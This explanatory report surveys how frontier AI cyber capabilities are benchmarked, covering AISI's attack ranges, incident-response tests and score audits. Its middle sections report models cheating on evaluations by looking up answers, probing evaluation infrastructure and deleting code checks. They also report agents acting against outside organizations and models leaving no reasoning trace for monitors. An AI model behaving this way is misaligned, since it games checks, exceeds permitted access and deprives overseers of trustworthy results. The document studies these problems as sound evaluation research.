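AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, to test whether models can link many steps together. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets, with a planted route of 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and a standard set of security tools, and can use up to 100 million tokens. As *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, the 32 steps form nine milestones, so an incomplete attack still earns credit.

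Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

The model initially failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. This was weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3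 of 10.

Partial credit shows where an agent stopped but not why. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a model could stall like this because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it is bad at sustaining a long plan. ExploitBench has less of this problem, because its agents don't have to pass through a whole network to reach the bug.

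Outside researchers can't easily repeat AISI's tests because the ranges are not public. AgentCyberRange is open. Besides its web applications, it has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The agent starts with the address of an entry point and, depending on the hint level, may also get a map of the network or details of known vulnerabilities. Software then checks the agent's claims against evidence from the running machines. The benchmark has 266 tasks, equal to its 110 web vulnerabilities plus its 156 machines, so an agent presumably gets credit for taking over part of a network. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 31.7% on the networks without hints and 46.3% with more concrete hints.

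### Zero Energy

AISI published the results of its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could find and exploit a route through a network whose design had passed a security review. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture.

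| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted route | Yes, with 32 steps | No |
| Starting point | Access to the network | Access to the network without login credentials, and an unintended path to internal services |
| Goal | Steal data from a protected database | Gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems |
| Automated defences | None | Endpoint protection and other standard controls |
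| Security team | None | None |
| Reported results | Attempts solved and average steps completed | Attempts solved |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

The agents knew the goal but nothing about how to reach it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI as saying that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. This may be partly because an agent in The Last Ones can succeed by recognising planted weaknesses, whereas in Zero Energy it has to work out whether any weakness exists.

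AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, which was a sensible choice for a test of security capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the results therefore don't reflect performance in public deployment.

Second, the network had automated endpoint protection, which watches individual machines for malicious activity, but no human or AI team to investigate alerts and respond.

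Third, the models started in a better position than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials, but they effectively had a foothold inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers this equivalent to starting from an assumed compromise.

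Some smaller simplifications also helped the models. AISI turned off some Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked poorly in its virtual machines. The systems also lacked the latest updates, with patches dating from before September 2026. The effects of other differences from a real company are harder to assess. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. The models had no internet access.

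### What a success establishes

The Zero Energy runs show that both Astra models can plan and carry out a long attack on a reasonably well-built network without human help. AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

A failure establishes much less. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, as AISI acknowledges.

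In both The Last Ones and Zero Energy, the agent effectively began inside, so neither tests whether a model can break in from outside. AgentCyberRange's web applications test this better. GPT-5.5 scored 16.1% on them, about half its score on the internal networks, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

The ranges also don't show whether a model could avoid detection. In AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, actions that would have set off security alerts carried no penalty, though a real attacker who sets off alerts may lose access within minutes. Zero Energy also left out evasion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, suggests that this omission is important. In Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on network attack simulation, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evading detection,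 it scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra failed to attack "fully hardened targets". This is consistent with AISI's result, because Zero Energy was hardened but had some protections switched off and nobody watching it.

Some of AgentCyberRange's networks include defences, such as antivirus software, decoy machines and a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The agents sometimes adapted their attacks to get past a machine's defences, but they also triggered decoys and left warning signs.

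None of these tests measures whether a model writes secure code by default. The agents in Zero Energy wrote tools for their own use, and nobody checked whether those tools were safe. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, was also among the agents in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, which tended to copy insecure code from the surrounding project. A model can therefore break into a hardened network and still copy code that lacks a safety check into somebody's program. A developer choosing a coding assistant would learn almost nothing from the Zero Energy result about how secure the assistant's code will be.

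### SecRespond and the defender's side

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ten cloud servers to test how well agents clean up after somebody else's attack. An agent that can attack a network is not necessarily good at this. The researchers carried out a complete attack on each server and then saved a copy of its disk. They chose the attacks based on data from 372 compromised servers, so the attacks resemble real incidents.

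The agent starts with a read-only copy of the disk, along with alerts, vulnerability scans and configuration checks from a security product. It investigates through the command line and must write reports on the intrusion, the vulnerabilities and the server's configuration, plus a plan to repair the damage.

A written report can't be graded by matching a flag, so security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, and three language models judged whether the agent's reports met them. The checkpoints allow detailed partial credit, but the verdicts are less certain than ExploitBench's. Nobody carries out the repair plans, so a plan could satisfy the judges and still fail in practice. The attack is already over when the test begins, so the agent never faces an opponent who reacts.

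Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 23 models, averaging 72.4% across detection and planning. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten servers. The agents usually found the problems that alerts pointed to but often missed traces that hadn't triggered one. The average detection score was 75.4% for the intrusion and 58.8% for the mechanisms attackers leave behind to keep their access.

Every model was better at detecting problems than at planning repairs, with a gap of 34.7 points for GPT-5.5. The models tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest. GPT-5.5's small lead over Opus 4.7 in attack on ExploitBench did not carry over to defence.

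### How quickly the tests saturate

A test is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them or show progress, and AISI's short tasks are nearly saturated. AISI uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

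The set has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows for The Last Ones, because success rates without this limit are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit also makes a model's score depend partly on how efficiently it uses tokens.

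Models seem to have saturated ExploitBench within a few months. In May 2026, the best model ran its own code on 18 of 41 bugs. Later that year, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. The two figures may not be comparable, since the security company MindFort describes the test behind OpenAI's score as a set of 20 bugs. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a separate collection of exploitation tasks. The drop from 100% to 39% could mean that the recent bugs are harder, or that the model had learned about the older ones in training.

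AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would also soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models. It then spent five months designing, building and securing a new range, Zero Energy, which models solved the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

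The range still distinguished some models. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored within 15 points of GPT-6 Astra in every category reported above, but in Zero Energy it failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra completed every run that finished. However, success rates in Zero Energy don't distinguish the two Astra models, and a stronger model couldn't score higher.

AgentCyberRange and SecRespond appear to leave more room for improvement. The best scores are 31.7% for unaided attacks on networks in AgentCyberRange and 72.4% for incident response in SecRespond. But those scores come from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are several releases old, and newer models may already do much better.

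Evaluators can make tests harder by changing the conditions as well as by adding steps. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges, and the next version of Zero Energy will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

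## Checks on whether interactive scores mean what they seem to mean

An agent can obtain a flag without breaking into anything, and it may miss a flag even when it is capable of breaking in. To find out what happened, evaluators read the transcript, which records what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the replies it got. Such audits have found some scores that are too high and others that are too low.

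### Attempts to cheat

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an audit of its own security tests. The audit defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action taken to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. The definition does not require intent to deceive. Common examples are searching the internet for the solution, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

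AISI had a language model read the transcripts and mark the runs in which a model tried to cheat. The team revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases, though any remaining false alarms would inflate the figures.

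These are attempts, so they don't show that 8% to 14% of AISI's results are false. AISI's staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability results, and to their knowledge no model has cheated in those results without being caught. This review probably rules out much inflation from obvious cheating, but AISI could sincerely make the same statement if its reviewers had missed some cheating.

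The models' answers and written reasoning also give reviewers limited help. When AISI asked about the cheating, models described it as wrong less than half the time. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorized. AISI expects its detection methods may become less effective as models improve.

A week after publishing the analysis, AISI discovered that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against people and organizations outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation, so it learned of the behavior from a general network alarm. The evaluation was still under way, so a later review of the transcripts might have caught the behavior anyway. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed.

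### How to score a run that cheated

Even when evaluators catch every cheating run, they have to decide how to count those runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate, using software rather than security tasks. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

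| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The standard method, which counts runs with shortcuts as failures, gives too low a figure if the model could have solved those tasks honestly. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

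AISI's manual review has the same limitation. A reviewer can establish that a model cheated during a run, but not what it would have achieved by following the rules.

### Answers online and loose graders

The tests are partly to blame for misleading scores. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes an audit by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the model broke no stated rule, because the score can mislead either way.

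Cybench's puzzles come from past competitions, and many have published solutions. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. Agents also found a flag in a configuration file that the testers had accidentally left accessible.

CVE-Bench, a set of tasks based on known vulnerabilities in web applications, had a different flaw. The agent is supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability, but the grader checks for an effect on the server, such as whether it has stopped responding. GPT-4o passed one task by overloading the server with data, without using the vulnerability. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that those tasks were flawed. CAISI had not told agents that they must use the specified vulnerability or that they could not look up Cybench solutions, but it has since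 added clearer rules.

Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but the models tested were from 2025 or earlier. Weak grading also affects tests outside security. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) audits ten agent benchmarks from several fields and finds that an agent could game all of them, mostly because of flaws in the overall design rather than in individual tasks.

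Web access can greatly affect scores. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from *CTFusion* (2026), a benchmark that uses live competitions. Adding web search to an agent raised its success rate from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions. Some of the gain may be legitimate, since people who solve these puzzles also look things up.

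### How often a flag follows an attack

Milner and colleagues audited successes instead of attempts to cheat. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 tasks from four capture-the-flag benchmarks. For each run, they identified the first step that exploited the target and where the flag first appeared, and counted the flag as backed by an attack only if the exploit came first. Two language models labelled the transcripts independently. Security researchers then judged a tenth of the runs without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of those that the flag appeared without an attack.

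The agents recovered 1,056 flags, 72.9% of them after executing an attack. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag in its reasoning, often a fair way to solve a puzzle about codes or compiled programs, and a person verified the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither an executed attack nor a verified derivation. That share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small collection of puzzles, to 31.0% on Cybench.

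Cheating explains few of the unsupported flags. The environment exposed the flag in 151 cases, while only 17 cases involved a memorized or looked-up answer. Reading an exposed flag usually breaks no rule, so a monitor for cheating would miss most of this score inflation.

Requiring an executed attack lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points. This overcorrects, because it also removes the legitimate derivations. The requirement also changed the ranking of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, but with only six models, a few small differences in score can reorder them that much.

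Reading the whole transcript seems to have no easy substitute. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that searches for keywords in the command that produced the flag, and it raised an alarm for 28% of the flags backed by an attack and 29% of the unsupported ones. A command that prints the readable text inside a program, for example, can be part of a serious analysis or can reveal a flag the designer forgot to hide.

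### Broken tasks and refusals

Some tasks are impossible to solve as intended. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a paper on training security agents, excludes nine of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, an early capture-the-flag benchmark. Seven rely on servers that have shut down, and two involve images that a text-only model can't process. An agent that solved the other 91 would score 91% on the full set. *CyberEvolver* (2026) excludes eight of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench because they would not start.

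Agents sometimes pass broken tasks. Milner and colleagues describe an InterCode-CTF run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine, but called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag. In a Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target website and took the flag from the organizers' published solution. The graders counted both runs as solved. A broken task can therefore lower one model's score and raise another's.

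Impossible tasks may also encourage cheating. AISI's most striking case of a model trying to get into the evaluation infrastructure came from a task that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable. After the July incident, in which some prompts wrongly implied that there was no solution within the rules, AISI began adding checks that the intended solution works.

Refusals are a separate cause of low scores. AISI deals with them by having the developers' security filters switched off, as in Zero Energy. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one with fewer safeguards. Most academic teams have no such access, but they could at least report refusals separately so that readers don't mistake them for lack of skill.

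### Weak scaffolds and small budgets

The choice of scaffold can hide a good part of what a model can do. *CTFusion* includes results for GPT-4.1 in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, with three attempts at each task. The success rates by category imply that the model solved 35 tasks in EnIGMA and 26 in D-CIPHER. A tester who used only D-CIPHER would therefore have seen the model solve about a quarter fewer tasks than it did in EnIGMA. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the gap may be different for newer ones.

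The token budget has a larger effect. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models released in November 2025 gained more from large budgets than older models. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, which summarizes earlier work so that a long run can continue.

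In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the most capable models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours on AISI's short security tasks when given 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the same models had an 80% time horizon of 14 hours on the same tasks.

The estimate changes so much because the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in line with the time a human expert would need. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week of work would take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine how far a time horizon extends. No model in AISI's tests finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

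Small token budgets also make progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time came from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens, so it partly reflects that limit.

High-budget scores can also depend on the feedback a model receives. In the AISI security tests analysed in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the evaluator told the model whether it had succeeded, so a model that gave a wrong answer could keep working. This suits capture-the-flag tasks, where an attacker can often tell whether an attack has worked. But these scores can't be fairly compared with scores from a test that ends after one wrong submission.

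The audit removed false successes from Milner and colleagues' scores, but some false failures may remain, because the team stopped any attempt once it had cost $3 and counted it as a failure.

### Failure before the tested skill

Shao and colleagues' August 2026 study measures how often runs fail before the agent can use the skill under test. The main task tests reuse. An agent has to find a generated value on one of several services, complete a sequence of other steps, and then use the value to get the final result.

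Gemini 2.5 Flash completed this task in only 5 of its first 15 runs, but the low score seems to reflect trouble finding the value more than poor memory. It found the value in only six runs and completed the task in five of those. The transcripts suggested that it kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been reading the web pages on others.

To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues created 92 versions of the environment and ran the agent in each one under different conditions. In one, the agent received a hint about which services were websites and which was for remote login. In another, it received a message of the same length with no useful information. They later repeated the same experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

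| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, neutral message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Found the value, hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Completed the task, neutral message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Completed the task, hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Completed the task after finding the value | 97.6% | 36.1% |

For the older model, the hint removed most of the failures, so the problem was search and not memory. The newer model nearly always found the value without help, and the hint made it less likely to do so. It then usually failed at a later stage. (The hint's effect on its completion rate, 44.0% against 30.8%, could be due to chance.)

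The study does not establish why Gemini 3.7 Flash failed. The cause may be its memory or something else in the later steps. The limits on each run, including a cap of 1,024 output tokens per response, also stayed the same and may have suited the newer model less well. Whatever the cause, the diagnosis for one model did not hold for its successor, so evaluators can't audit a benchmark once and rely on the result for later models.

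Another of their tasks has a high success rate but doesn't test what it was designed to test, which is whether an agent retries a method after an unclear result. The two Gemini 2.5 models completed 18 of 20 runs, but no run reached the second unclear result that the comparison required, because the agents usually switched to another method after the first one.

### What partial credit adds

Partial credit can separate models that would all score zero on a pass-or-fail test. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten complete vulnerable machines. In preliminary runs, no model captured the final flag on any machine. The team therefore divided a published solution for each machine into checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the other nine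 models completed between 5% and 22%.

Deciding which checkpoints a run reached can take a person up to an hour per transcript, or several hours at first. Human raters agreed well with each other (average kappa of 0.78). In the best automatic method, one language model summarized the transcript and another judged the summary. This method agreed with the human raters almost as well (average kappa of 0.72). But a poor summary can leave out evidence the judge needs, and when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement with the human raters fell below chance whichever model did the judging.

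Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested only fairly cheap models, so the 35% figure is weak evidence of how well the strongest models of the time would have done. They also stopped every run after 60 steps. Some models used nearly all of these, so the limit may have held them back, although most progress came in the first 20 steps. The method also relies on each machine having only one route to the flag. The team saw no alternative routes in the runs it checked, but a stronger agent could find a quicker route that skips checkpoints and lose credit for them.

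Finding out why an agent stopped at a given checkpoint takes an experiment like Shao and colleagues' hint.

### Why one-answer tests escape most of this

In a fixed-prompt benchmark, the model writes its answer and stops before the grader starts. It can't read the test files, search for a solution or learn from a failed attempt what the grader checks. It also can't fail because of a confusing scaffold, a step limit or a mistake in an earlier step. Its code could in principle interfere with the tests when they run, but the model would have to write that code without seeing the tests.

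A model can still refuse a fixed prompt or may have seen it in training, and the scanner or exploit that judges the code can be wrong. But these problems are easier to check for in a fixed-prompt trial, which consists of one request and one answer, than in an interactive transcript of many million tokens.

An agent can pass a test without solving the problem as intended. CAISI found this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. In two cases, o3 looked up a later version of the software and used the published fix. In five of the 498 tasks, o4-mini passed by removing existing checks from the code or adding special handling for the test cases. These are general programming tasks, but security benchmarks built from old vulnerabilities have the same weakness, since the fixes are usually public. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline.

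### The price of cutting off the internet

Removing internet access is a bigger drawback in tests of offensive ability. CAISI saw agents use the internet mostly to install software, and sometimes to read documentation or consult a public database of factored numbers for cryptography puzzles. An agent without these resources may score below its real ability. As a compromise, CAISI allows agents in security tests to install software and visit a list of approved sites.

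AISI used to give agents internet access in its cyber ranges. OpenAI explains that this let them find their own tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. During 2026, agents in evaluations at several organizations acted on systems outside the test, and AISI stopped granting internet access by default. The change makes its tests safer but less like real attacks.

People in the industry disagree about whether to seal the tests off. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes a discussion about how to test these systems' real-world abilities without endangering real companies. According to The Next Web (2026), the testing company Irregular argues that a benchmark should bring models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Zero Energy departed from that scenario in two opposing ways, since the models had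 no internet access but had an unintended foothold inside the network.

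## Cost, repeatability and statistical precision

Researchers can check a published score by rescoring the saved outputs, running the model again on the same test, or rebuilding the test's software from scratch. People call all three reproducibility, but a score can pass one check and fail another.

### Scoring the same outputs again

A scanner reports the same findings for the same file as long as its rules stay the same. Von Arx and colleagues point out that many scanners are paid services whose vendors update them continuously, so a second scan of old programs may give different results. Lunghi and colleagues avoided this by freezing a copy of the 225 Semgrep rules they used. Pourleyli and colleagues give version numbers for both of their scanners, but they ran Semgrep on its "auto" setting, which takes rules from an online collection that changes over time. Installing the same version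 of Semgrep may therefore not be enough to repeat their scan.

Exploits are harder to repeat because they need working software to attack. Yu and colleagues checked that the tests and exploits for all 145 CASE-Bench tasks gave identical verdicts when repeated, but had to stabilize the start-up scripts of three tasks first.

When a language model is the judge, even the scores of saved outputs can vary by chance. Pourleyli and colleagues ran their attacking agent five times on each suspected weakness and counted it as confirmed only if at least three runs agreed.

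### Running the same model again

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so it should give the same answer every time. Lunghi and colleagues found that the model on their own server did this, but the two they reached through commercial services did not. A likely cause of the variation is that tiny rounding differences on the provider's machines sometimes change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, which can change the rest of the program. They ran the two commercial models three times and averaged the results.

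Agents' results can vary more between attempts because each step depends on the ones before it. Lee and Brumley report that, on the ExploitBench bugs where a model gained control inside V8's sandbox in at least one of three attempts, about 60% to 80% of attempts got that far. A repeat of a single successful attempt would therefore fail quite often.

Small details of the set-up can also affect the result. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten programming tasks under two agent names in the system prompt, with eight attempts per task. The estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts was 99% under one name and 79% under the other. Ten tasks are too few to show much about the effect of names, but anyone repeating a test should use the same system prompt, word for word.

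Benchmarks also count repeated attempts differently. Lee and Brumley's comparison lists the best of 30 attempts for CyberGym, the best of three for ExploitBench and a single attempt for ExploitGym. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts would have a 79% chance of credit under the best-of-30 rule, 14% under best-of-three and 5% with one attempt.

Jiang and colleagues describe a worse mistake, which is to treat the unit tests of one program as if they were separate attempts. Take a program that passes four of its ten tests. The usual formula for at least one success in five tries then gives

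$$1-\binom{6}{5}\Big/\binom{10}{5}=1-\frac{6}{252}\approx 98\%$$

although the model made only one attempt and failed. The formula needs the number of independent attempts and the number that fully succeeded. In a small trial on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task.

### Rebuilding old software

A test that runs old software may not last as long as a set of fixed prompts like LLMSecEval's, which will still be readable in twenty years. Yu and colleagues picked 236 CVEs as candidates for CASE-Bench and could use 144. Old versions of the software would not build in 41 cases, and in another 30 the published exploit did not work. These two technical problems ruled out about 30% of the candidates, even though the team had looked for CVEs that seemed reproducible, for example because somebody had published an exploit. In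 the remaining 21 cases, the vulnerable code was too scattered to make a single task.

Excluding projects that no longer build also affects what the benchmark measures. The remaining projects may be better maintained, and models may write safer or less safe code for them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours reproducible vulnerabilities.

A test that works when it comes out can stop working later. Lee and Brumley describe this as a problem for CyberGym, since a bug may behave differently when the libraries around it change. Their own grader uses prebuilt copies of V8 that come with each container, five of the vulnerable version and four of the fixed one. The recipe for rebuilding a container fixes the operating system's packages and V8's libraries to the versions available on a particular date. The drawback is that each container takes up about 80 gigabytes uncompressed,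 so all 41 could need more than three terabytes.

### Tests and models that outsiders cannot use

Keeping a test private, as AISI does with The Last Ones, keeps its solutions out of models' training data but also prevents other researchers from repeating the results. AISI has published a paper on Zero Energy, but a written description of a network isn't enough to rerun an attack on it.

Even with a copy of the range, most researchers couldn't repeat AISI's test, because they can't get the model. According to Constantin, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards against misuse switched off. The top of ExploitBench's ranking is hard to reproduce for the same reason, even though Lee and Brumley released their code and containers. They had access to Claude Mythos Preview under an agreement with Anthropic, and they published transcripts only from the public models.

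There are partial remedies. BaxBench published its tasks without reference solutions, which limits what a model can learn from the benchmark. Von Arx and colleagues released the pipeline that generates AutoBaxBench's tasks, so others can make new ones. They also used a different set of models to build a second set of 40 scenarios, and the ranking of the tested models on this set correlated at more than 0.9 with their ranking on AutoBaxBench. This is better evidence than rerunning the same 40 tasks, because it shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular set. Doing the same for a cyber range would be very expensive.

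### Building costs and running costs

| Test | Building | Running | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBaxBench | About 2 hours of computing, $4 in model fees and 15 minutes of human checking per scenario | 560 programs per model | von Arx and colleagues |
| CASE-Bench | Several expert hours per environment | $38,000 for 98,730 single answers and 1,305 agent runs | Yu and colleagues |
| Attacks on files that scanners had passed | Used existing datasets | 77 seconds for the scans, then 96.3 million tokens and almost 29 hours for the rest | Pourleyli and colleagues |
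| ExploitBench | About 4,900 lines of custom software, plus the containers | From $0.77 to $204 per attempt, depending on the model | Lee and Brumley |
| Zero Energy | Five months | About $50 for the fastest successful run | Constantin |

The $50 for Zero Energy is a poor guide to the usual cost of a run because it is an estimate for a single GPT-6.2 Astra run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Constantin gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for that model's successful runs, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's. Multiplying each model's median cost by its number of successful runs gives a rough combined total of $6,700. This is less than the cost of employing one security engineer for the five months it took to build the range.

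Building the environments probably cost more than running the experiments for CASE-Bench too. Yu and colleagues don't price their experts' time, but if each environment took four hours at $50 an hour, the 236 candidates would have cost about $47,000, compared with $38,000 for running every experiment. This estimate leaves out the task descriptions, tests and reviews. Two experts also did every manual step independently, and 38 tasks needed a second round of review, nine of which needed a third.

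Automation makes scenarios much cheaper to build, but people still have to check the results. Von Arx and colleagues estimate that a person needs three hours to build a BaxBench scenario by hand and 15 minutes to check one written by their pipeline. At the same $50 an hour, the check costs $12.50, about three times the model fees. The pipeline also uses most of its tokens to refine tests and exploits, and far fewer to invent scenarios. Fifteen minutes is a short time to judge whether a set of attacks covers everything important.

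Pourleyli and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of scanning with attacking. Two scanners processed 1,355 files in 77 seconds and used no tokens. The language-model stages then took more than a thousand times as long, although they covered only the 654 files that had passed. Each attempt to confirm a suspected weakness used 36,388 tokens on average, and the longest used 219,084 and took over 20 minutes. The study found at least partial evidence of an exploitable weakness in 95 files, and its total token use averages about a million for each of them. The team concludes that attacks like these are better suited to selected files than to checking every file.

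In CASE-Bench, an agent run cost $0.91 to $1.41, while a single answer from the same model with the best retrieval method cost $0.05 to $0.09. The agents cost 12 to 18 times as much but produced correct and secure code at nearly the same rate.

ExploitBench is an exception to the rule that building costs more, at least for the strongest models. Its 2,337 attempts cost roughly $108,000, based on the average costs Lee and Brumley give for each model and set-up. More than half was spent on Mythos Preview. Costs depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 cost $51 per attempt in the standard scaffold and $10 in Codex, where it got at least as far on most measures. Sending requests directly to the providers, so that the models could reuse text they had already processed, halved the cost per attempt without changing the scores.

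### The precision of a vulnerability rate

Running costs matter for statistics because they limit how many tasks and attempts a tester can afford. Suppose a scanner flags 40% of a model's answers to LLMSecEval's 150 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{150}}\approx 7.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the rate would be somewhere between about 32% and 48%. But the 150 prompts come from only 54 scenarios, with up to three from each. Three descriptions of nearly the same program will often lead a model to make the same mistake three times. If prompts from the same scenario always gave the same result, the test would in effect contain 54 prompts, and the margin would be 13 points. The true margin is somewhere between 8 and 13, depending on how alike the prompts are. With a correlation of 0.5 within scenarios, it would be about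 11.

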